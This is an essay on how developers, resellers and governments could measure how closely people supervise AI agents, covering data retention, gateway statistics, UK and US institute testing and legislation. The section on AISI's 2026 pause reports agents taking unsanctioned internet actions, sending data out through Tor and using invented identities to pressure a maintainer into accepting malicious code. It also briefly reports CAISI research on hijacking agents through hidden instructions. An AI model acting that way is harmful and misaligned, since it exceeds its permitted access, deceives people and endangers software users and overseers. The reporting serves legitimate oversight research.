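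Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, made the fullest case against the rule. He argued that regulated and European companies bought models through Bedrock because AWS stood between them and the developer, and that the rule turned AWS into a conduit. Customers now had to treat Anthropic as another company processing their data, which meant amending contracts and reconsidering the legal basis for each use. He also worried that American authorities could obtain the retained data under the US CLOUD Act. Anthropic wrote on its help page that the data would be inside AWS, but AWS said the data would leave.

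Farris was angriest about the lack of notice. The setting went live with the models, before security teams had heard of it, and one call could change it for a whole account. A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the requirement a deal-breaker. Another commenter said their firm, which has health data, had the necessary legal agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic.

### How the rule changed

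AWS has since changed its system so that it keeps and reviews the content itself. AWS's *Data retention* now lists five settings:

- `none`: AWS stores neither prompts nor outputs.
- `default`: the model's own policy applies. AWS may keep content for safety purposes, but the developer does not receive it.
- `aws_review`: AWS may keep the content and have its own staff review it, if the model's developer requires human review.
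- `provider_data_share`: a legacy setting that now has the same effect as `aws_review`.
- `inherit`: a project takes its setting from the account, and an account from the model's default.

Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock blocks requests to it from customers whose setting is stricter. The Fable models require `aws_review`. If a customer chooses that setting, AWS still stores nothing from models that permit `none`, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

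Anthropic's broader reply to the objections was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme it designed with more than 100 customers, announced in September and released in public beta in November. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company defends storing data long enough to compare sessions and accounts, but lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and on Bedrock and Google's cloud the reseller runs the monitoring (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

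While they wait, customers eligible for the scheme again have zero data retention on the Fable models, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promises until 31 December 2026. One bank's Fable traffic could therefore move from 30-day retention to no retention, and then to storage that the bank controls, within about seven months. Autonomy figures calculated from the retained data would have a break in the series at each change.

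Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the retention rule beyond the first two models, adding Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from 9 November. Anthropic can designate others. The list includes no Opus, Sonnet or Haiku model. What a developer can see of agents' activity therefore depends on which of its models the customer picks, and a customer who dislikes retention can pick an older or smaller one.

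By default, OpenAI keeps API content for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, but approved customers can have zero data retention even on its most advanced models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity, but not the content behind it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models, with notice. Google's terms also allow zero retention, according to Zed, which lists an exception only for designated models such as Anthropic's.

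Some of the traffic that companies keep is also a better sample than the rest. On Bedrock, AWS keeps all Fable traffic, but for OpenAI's proprietary models it keeps only requests that a classifier has flagged. The full traffic could be used to estimate how often people supervise agents, but the flagged requests could not, because the classifier selected them for looking suspicious.

It is unclear whether anyone may use safety data for such an estimate. At the launch, Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or for any purpose unrelated to safety. Counting how often agents act without approval could plausibly qualify as safety work, especially since Anthropic wants its monitoring to catch agents that misbehave on their own. A report on which industries use agents most would be harder to justify. Customers who agreed to abuse detection may also not have expected their work to appear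 in published statistics, even as part of a total. Anthropic could settle this by stating in its terms whether the data may be used for aggregate autonomy figures.

Even with permission, Anthropic would not regain the access it has given up. Each month it could calculate totals from the content it keeps for 30 days and then delete that content, but AWS, Google or the customer holds the rest.

### Local and multi-provider agents

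A developer's logs can also miss parts of a job when an agent uses models from several companies. People run OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on their own machines and connect it to whichever models they like. A user could plan a trip with Claude, send the web searches to a cheaper model through a gateway, and have a local model sort the confirmation emails. Anthropic would receive the planning and the gateway would receive the searches, so each company's log would show a short, simple task. Only the user's machine would have a record of the whole job.

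There is little public data on such agents. *LLM Rankings*, from OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, includes a list of top apps. But OpenRouter can count an agent's work only when users send it through the gateway.

That gateway is still the best public source on use across developers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They could see each request's time, model, number of tokens and whether the model called a tool, along with some technical details, but not the prompts or outputs. By late 2025, open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and requests that ended with a tool call made up a growing share of tokens. These changes fit a shift towards agents, but such metadata do not show whether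 a person approved the model's actions.

OpenRouter's data are less representative of how people use language models than Aubakirova and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, claim. People come to a gateway like OpenRouter to compare models and prices, and someone who uses ChatGPT or a Claude subscription doesn't need one. Roleplay accounted for about half of all open-weight tokens, a share one wouldn't expect at a hospital or an insurer. The data on topics come from a small sample of users who agreed to share information for a discount. The researchers are more careful about small models, whose share fell on OpenRouter. They note that people often run these models on their own machines, so total use may have grown.

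The platform's figures for 2026 show a much larger change. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to "agentic" API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software, up from 19% in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that OpenRouter classifies each key by a monthly score, so if a customer uses one key for both chat and agents, all of its tokens count toward a single category.

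Counting tokens also exaggerates the growth of agents, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. A 50-step job then processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and about 1.3 million in all. A 100-step job processes about 5.1 million, four times as many for twice the work. If agents' jobs became longer, their share of tokens would rise steeply even if their share of jobs did not. The rise from 19% to 79% is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that agents now do four fifths of the tasks or that they work unsupervised.

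Use of open-weight models has grown too. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that they processed 56% of the tokens in August on a second gateway, run by the software company Vercel. On OpenRouter, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in one week of November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A gateway sends requests for an open-weight model to companies that host it, and those companies have records. But the gateway's figures do not include use of the same model when someone runs it at home.

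### What the missing share does to a trend

An invented example shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose a developer sees 40% of all agent activity, and 30% of what it sees is unsupervised. If *s* is the share it sees, *u* the unsupervised rate within that share and *x* the unknown rate elsewhere, the rate for the whole market is

*su* + (1 − *s*)*x*.

The activity the developer sees contributes 0.4 × 30%, or 12 percentage points, to the market rate. The market rate is therefore 12% if everyone else supervises every agent (*x* is zero), and 72% if nobody else supervises any, since the other 60% of activity would then be unsupervised. Without information about that other activity, the developer can only say that the market rate is between 12% and 72%.

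A year later the developer sees 30% of activity, perhaps because customers have moved to resellers and open-weight models, and 35% of the activity it sees is unsupervised.

| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity the developer sees | 40% | 30% |
| Unsupervised share of what it sees | 30% | 35% |
| Lowest possible market rate | 12% | 10.5% |
| Highest possible market rate | 72% | 80.5% |

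The developer could truthfully report that unsupervised work had risen by five percentage points among its customers, but across the market it could have fallen by as much as 61.5 points or risen by as much as 68.5.

That remains true even if behaviour elsewhere does not change. If the unseen rate is 10% in both years, the market rate falls from 18% to 17.5%, but if it is 50% in both years, the market rate rises from 42% to 45.5%. The market rate falls if the unseen rate is below 15% and rises if it is above 15%, and the developer cannot tell which is the case.

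More coverage reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If coverage is the same in both years, a developer must see more than about 95% of activity before a five-point rise among its observed users proves that the market rate rose. The extremes are unlikely in practice, and reasonable assumptions about the unseen part would narrow the range. The conclusion would then depend heavily on those assumptions, so a developer should publish them with the result. It would also have to estimate its own share of activity, which requires a figure for total agent activity that no company has.

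### Filling the gaps

Developers could pool their statistics. Each would calculate the same measure for the same month and send only totals to a common body, as some drug safety networks do. Suppose the pool covers 80% of activity in both years, and the unsupervised rate within it rises from 32% to 37%. The market rate then lies between 25.6% and 45.6% in the first year and between 29.6% and 49.6% in the second. These ranges are much narrower, at 20 points each, but they still overlap, so the market rate may not have risen. The companies also lack a common definition of supervision and would need a way to avoid counting one OpenClaw job as three small ones.

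Resellers could fill part of the remaining gap. AWS knows how much its customers use each model, and OpenRouter has shown that a company can count tool calls without reading any text. Monthly totals would be cheap to produce and would reveal little about anyone. They would help most in estimating the size of each part of the market. They would help less in measuring supervision, because a reseller does not normally see whether a person approved an action inside the customer's software. To estimate supervision, AWS would have to analyse the Fable content it keeps for abuse detection, which would be unwise without asking customers first, given the reaction in June.

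Customers' own logs are the most promising source of data on supervision. A company that runs an agent can link requests across several developers' models and record who approved an action and whether anyone later reviewed the work. Jellyfish's figures on Claude Code show that an outside firm can already collect some of this data. Under the new safeguards schemes from Anthropic and OpenAI, many large customers will also keep the content in their own storage, where automated systems will read across it. The same arrangement could produce a monthly count of supervised and unsupervised sessions, and only the count would need to leave the company.

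The weakness is selection bias, because companies that volunteer are probably those with good records and nothing embarrassing in them. A random sample of companies required to respond would be much better, although only a government could impose that requirement. It would still miss individuals who run open-weight models at home. Tracking them would require surveys or opt-in telemetry, and the people most determined to keep their agents private would be the least likely to take part.

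## The UK AI Security Institute's trend reports and tool monitoring

A government can gather some evidence about agents without seeing anyone's logs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the capabilities of advanced models, mostly with their developers' cooperation. It also counts the tools that programmers publish for agents, and these counts come closer to showing what people use agents for.

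### Two years of model tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the institute's first public account of the trends in its tests and covers more than 30 models tested since November 2023. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Experts estimated how long each task would take a person, and AISI normally ran each model ten times on each task. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete without human direction rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

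AISI designed its tests so that the agents worked alone. The results, like METR's time horizons, therefore measure what agents can do, not how people use them. If the success rate on hour-long tasks rose to 90%, AISI's figures would not show whether a company had stopped checking its agent's work or had given the agent harder jobs and kept checking just as carefully.

Most of the charts show the best result so far, so their lines can never fall. This suits a study of what is possible, and AISI has said it focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. The lines do not show the progress of the older or cheaper models that many people use.

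The dates can also mislead, because AISI plots each result at the model's original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. If a model came out in March and AISI tested an improved version from September, the improved version's result appears on the chart in March. AISI acknowledges that this makes early models look stronger than they were and later progress look slower.

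Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it divide up a task. An improved scaffold raised the same model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising the usual cap on computing power also changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) adds that AISI thinks the most informative tests may be expensive. That would make them harder to repeat every few months.

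AISI's estimates of progress in cybersecurity show how much these choices matter. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared, and is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Progress probably accelerated, since AISI found that later models exceeded its earlier trends, but readers need to know the period and the limit before comparing the two rates.

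A test can also become too easy. In the 2025 report, models had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in a simulated attack on a computer network. A year later, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulation AISI had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Once models reliably solve a test, it can no longer measure improvement, so AISI has to build a harder one and work out how its scores relate to the old ones.

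### Sorting financial tools by autonomy level

The trends report also contains a small study of deployment, based on MCP servers. These are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common open standard. One server might let an agent read a calendar, and another might let it send money.

AISI collected 27,899 listings from the code-sharing site GitHub and two catalogues of MCP servers. It used a language model, with human review, to sort more than 1,000 finance-related servers into five autonomy levels. Servers at the top two levels can carry out transactions. Their share of newly published servers grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the last month.

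The chart shows how many servers were published, although AISI calls this usage data. A server that nobody has installed counts as much as one that thousands use every day. AISI also did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

The study's "autonomy level" is a misleading name, because it measures something closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency. For example, a cryptocurrency tool gets the same level whether a firm makes its agent ask a manager before every transfer or lets it trade without approval.

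### From 73,338 listings to 177,436 tools

A much larger study, *How are AI agents used?*, followed in March 2026. In it, Merlin Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, searched for MCP servers on GitHub and in Smithery, a public registry, then checked two popular lists for prominent ones he had missed. The GitHub search covered projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred, which is roughly like bookmarking.

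This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each remaining entry was a real server and not documentation or unrelated code. He kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

Claude then used each tool's name, description and required inputs to put it into one of three groups, which Stein adapted from a taxonomy by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. Perception tools read data (e.g. fetching database records), reasoning tools analyse it (e.g. calculating statistics), and action tools change something outside the agent (e.g. placing a trade).

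To check Claude's classifications, Stein recruited 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning. They sorted samples of 100 items without seeing Claude's answers, which is a stricter test than asking whether an answer looks acceptable. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

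People and Claude agreed less on whether a server was general-purpose (such as one that controls a web browser) or narrow (such as one that connects to a single company's service). They agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3, so the study's findings about general-purpose tools deserve less confidence than those about action tools.

Stein collected tool descriptions on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that date, and on 1 February 2026 for newer servers. He did not track changes to individual servers. If a server started in January 2025 with tools that only read data and added a payment tool in August, it appears in his data as able to make payments from January. If it added the payment tool in November, the tool is missing from his data. Servers probably gain action tools more often than they lose them, so the growth in action tools was likely larger than his data show.

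### What the download figures measure

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on npm and PyPI, the standard public package registries for JavaScript and Python. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for controlling browsers and whole computers accounted for most of the increase. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%, so the trend is not limited to hobbyists' projects.

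The figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth. They leave out servers that companies host remotely, ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and tools that businesses build for themselves. Many agents also have built-in tools for editing files or running commands, which never appear in a public registry.

Download figures count how often a server is installed, not how often it is run. A software firm that sets up a fresh virtual machine for each of 500 coding jobs may download the same server 500 times in a month, while an accountant who installs a server once and uses it every day for a year adds one download. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

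Package sites also record downloads of whole servers, not individual tools, so Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. This gives more weight to servers with many tools. For example, suppose two servers are each downloaded 1,000 times. One has 20 tools for controlling a browser, 15 of which take actions, and the other has two tools that only search. Action tools then account for 15,000 of 22,000 uses, or 68%. Someone who installed the first server only to read web pages would still count as using all 15 action tools.

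Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of downloads on npm, and 13 account for 42.9% on PyPI. Misclassifying one of them could distort the trend more than hundreds of errors elsewhere, and an average agreement rate of 81% does not show whether Claude classified these servers correctly. A researcher could check the tools on the most popular servers by hand in a few days, which would make the trend much more reliable.

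Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, so the 27% figure describes its first users. Monthly downloads then grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Some of the increase in action tools may reflect agents switching to MCP for work they were already doing by other means. The figures are better evidence about what people connect to agents through MCP than about everything agents do.

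Stein acknowledges that none of these figures measures how closely people supervise agents. For evidence on supervision, he cites a survey of organisations that deploy agents, in which 68% restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Repeating that survey every year with the same questions would reveal more about how much autonomy organisations allow their agents than download counts do.

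### Payments and the Bank of England

Stein found 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, roughly a 34-fold increase. The total number of tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payments may therefore not have become a larger share of what developers publish, even though agents gained many more ways to move money.

Publishing a server has also become easier. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% to 62% over those 13 months. A large number of payment servers is therefore weaker evidence of demand for them, though Stein reports that downloads of these servers also grew.

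Classification errors have a larger effect on a rare category like this one. Six human validators agreed with Claude's payment classifications 83% of the time. If Claude wrongly labelled even 2% of the other 17,810 servers as able to make payments, those 356 servers would make up more than a fifth of the payment servers counted. The count also misses payments made through general-purpose tools. For example, an agent can buy things from an online shop by controlling a browser with a saved bank card.

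Stein also estimated the stakes of the work that tools support, using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. He describes finance as an exception, with more action tools than the general pattern predicts. But that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so the number of payment servers is stronger evidence than finance's departure from it.

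Stein's monitor is part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. Financial authorities want to know whether agents could make markets or payment systems less stable. For instance, if many banking agents run on the same model, they might all withdraw money at once. Cryptocurrency is a particular concern because it has less regulatory oversight and transfers are harder to reverse.

Public tools can give a regulator an early warning. A server that connected agents to wallets at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025. An official version followed in April, and Coinbase's website announced a wallet for agents in the middle of the year. Surveys of financial firms had still not picked up such wallets when Stein wrote. He compares four sources that a government could use:

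| Source | Early signal | Identifies who is using agents | Covers private, high-stakes use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools and downloads | Yes | Poorly | No |
| Company websites, news and job advertisements | Yes | Partly | No |
| Interviews and surveys of regulated firms | No, months or a year late | Yes | Possibly, if firms must answer |
| Developers' usage data | Only once people use the tool | Yes | Partly |

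Stein recommends starting with public tools, then using surveys, interviews and usage data to investigate the findings. This order suits a central bank, which can approach the firms it supervises. If the monitor shows a sharp rise in tools for direct cryptocurrency payments, the Bank can ask those firms whether they use such tools, how much money their agents move and who approves each transfer. The answers about approval would provide evidence of how the agents are supervised, which the monitor lacks.

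To judge the danger to financial stability, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how far those transactions cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and how closely agents' behaviour is correlated. Download counts measure none of these. The study reports no supervisory decision by the Bank that resulted from the monitor, so the collaboration is better evidence that a regulator wants such data than that the data have improved regulation.

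### Access by consent

AISI's tests of proprietary models depend on the companies' cooperation. Whittaker describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with AISI as voluntary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI has also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

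AISI tests models through an API, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. This lets it send its own requests to a model, but not see anyone else's.

AISI says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. A company that disliked the results could still stop cooperating, and the trend data would then leave out that company's new models. AISI depends less on consent for open-weight models, which it can download. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3.

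The trends report does not name any model or company. AISI says the aim is to show broad trends, not to compare developers. But without names, readers cannot tell whether one company or several produced the improvement, outside researchers cannot retest the models to check the results, and customers cannot see where the product they use falls on the chart.

AISI names companies elsewhere. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI was therefore willing to publish an unwelcome finding about a company whose cooperation it needs. Naming the models in the next trends report would make the series much more useful, and this example suggests developers might accept it.

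The tool study does not need a developer's permission. The registries are public, Stein published the instructions he gave Claude to classify the tools, and he offers the data on request, so another team could repeat the work. This makes the study more independent than the model tests, although it still relies on a commercial model that Anthropic could withdraw.

AISI's work exposes little about people who use agents, because its model tests consist mostly of artificial tasks and its tool study uses public descriptions and download totals. This protects users' privacy better than studying developers' logs would, but AISI therefore does not observe the interactions in which people supervise agents.

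AISI is also part of the government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the findings will inform policy and that AISI's evaluations feed into dealings with AI companies and national security partners. When the trends report came out, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These ties give AISI's evidence a direct route to people who can act on it, but they also put the institute close to politicians who may find some results inconvenient.

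Political priorities can change what AISI measures. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise security. Testing AI models for hacking or biological weapons capabilities clearly fits that purpose, but a yearly count of how often office workers let agents send emails without approval fits less well and would be easy to drop if the budget shrank.

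### The 2026 pause and the missing second edition

AISI had to suspend part of its testing in the summer of 2026. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been running seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

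In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the results do not show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use.

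The incident is also a small example of exercised autonomy. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days because AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design.

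The changes were necessary, but they may have caused a series break as well as a gap of about two months. An agent that could download a hacking tool in July might be blocked from downloading it in October. A lower score would then reflect the new network rules rather than a weaker model. AISI could measure the effect by using the new rules to retest some of the models it tested before July.

The general trends series still has only one edition. AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts on 25 November 2026 did not include a second. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published a week later, covers the narrower question of whether monitors can catch misbehaving agents. AISI also published many tests of individual models during 2026, but readers who want to extend the 2025 charts have to work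 out which of these results are comparable.

AISI's online dashboard for the tool series covers November 2024 to February 2026, and its list of posts shows no later update. *How are AI agents used?* puts action tools at 27% of downloads at the start of the series, while AISI's web summary of the study gives 24%. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but it would matter to someone measuring a change of a few percentage points in a later year. AISI could solve this by publishing dated versions of the data, with a note of what changed in each.

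Repeating the study will also become less informative if agents rely more on general-purpose tools. These grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months, and a browser tool's description doesn't show whether an agent is using it to read the news or file a tax return. Stein suggests tracking "skills", the written instructions an agent follows for a particular kind of job, because they are more specific. He also expects the method to stop working if agents build their own tools as needed, since those tools would never reach a public registry.

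## Government access in the United States and the European Union

The UK institute sees only what developers agree to show it. American and European authorities have legal powers to demand more, but those powers mostly produce models, documents and incident reports. Suppose a financial regulator wants to know how often banks' AI agents send payments that no employee approved. If it gets the model, it can test whether the model is able to make payments unaided. The developer's documents will describe the safeguards, and an incident report will describe one payment that went badly wrong. To measure how common unapproved payments are, and whether they are increasing, the regulator needs usage data collected in the same way over time.

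### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted that week. Its new mandate stressed voluntary standards, national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the assessment of foreign AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift from safety to security across federal AI policy.

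CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. The institute announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The tests after release are also tests of the model, and the published descriptions don't mention CAISI receiving records of what customers' agents do. The Congressional Research Service says the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results.

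Some of CAISI's work concerns agents directly. In January 2025, staff at the institute studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Their new attacks raised the success rate against an agent built on a Claude model from 11% to 81%. In early 2026, CAISI asked for public comments on agent security, including how companies can restrict and monitor what deployed agents can access, and NIST started a standards initiative for agents. For tracking autonomy, the standards may be more useful than the tests. If every agent product logged approvals and interruptions in the same format, a company could compare the agents it buys from different developers, which it can't do now.

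CAISI's reporting is fragile. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July, so the pause was short or partial. CAISI has no statute of its own. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would give it one and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would make CAISI harder to abolish but not protect it from an administration that disliked its findings.

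### The secret framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

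This arrangement lets the government test a model and perhaps see confidential documents about it. The 30 days end before ordinary customers have the model, so officials cannot use that time to observe how people supervise it. The criterion also has little to do with autonomy. The framework would cover an excellent hacking model that asks permission at every step, but not a mediocre model that millions of office workers leave running unattended.

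The administration finished the framework by early August and briefed a few companies, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" and leaves out open models. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies in the process were essentially relying on memory, and that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that models cause before release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer for a process they know little about.

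*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who has a copy and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, which tests some American models before release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August and later sued. In September it narrowed the request to four categories, including the framework's text and its legal basis. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses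 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Conner doubts that the framework is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that no company could miss the threat. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to a president having such power in secret and without limits from Congress. Just Security published an argument that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a basis in statute. Both views can be right, because a court has nothing to rule on when a company complies with an informal request.

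The secrecy would also keep outsiders from interpreting any trend. If the National Security Agency lowered its threshold, more models would be covered even if none had changed, and outsiders could not tell why the number had risen. According to a Cato Institute analysis, secret results also reassure nobody and invite suspicion of favouritism. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models are under review. This seems right, and dated versions of that measure would let outsiders see when the rules changed.

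The administration has meanwhile obtained promises of outside audits. In September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for internal monitoring and independent audits but has no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor could in principle check a company's figures on approvals and interruptions. But the commitment concerns models' capabilities and alignment, so a company could fulfil it without showing an auditor any usage data.

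The U.S. Federal Trade Commission could collect usage data under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order companies to file special reports even when it suspects no wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about their companion chatbots. The commission could ask agent developers how often users auto-approve actions, and repeat the order each year. However, these studies usually take years, and the commission's priorities change with its leadership.

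### Evaluators inside companies

Congress could replace the informal system with a legal one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
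| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

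To enforce such a rule, CAISI would need a way to measure oversight. If the rule required a person to review every change that agents make to a company's training code, an evaluator inside the company could check how long reviewers spend on each change, how many they reject, and whether they catch a faulty change planted as a test. Counting approvals would not be enough, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Repeated every quarter, these checks would directly track exercised autonomy in a place where unsupervised agents could do unusual damage. They would not cover the company's customers unless the final text also gave evaluators access to product telemetry.

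Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. President Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, according to Duball.

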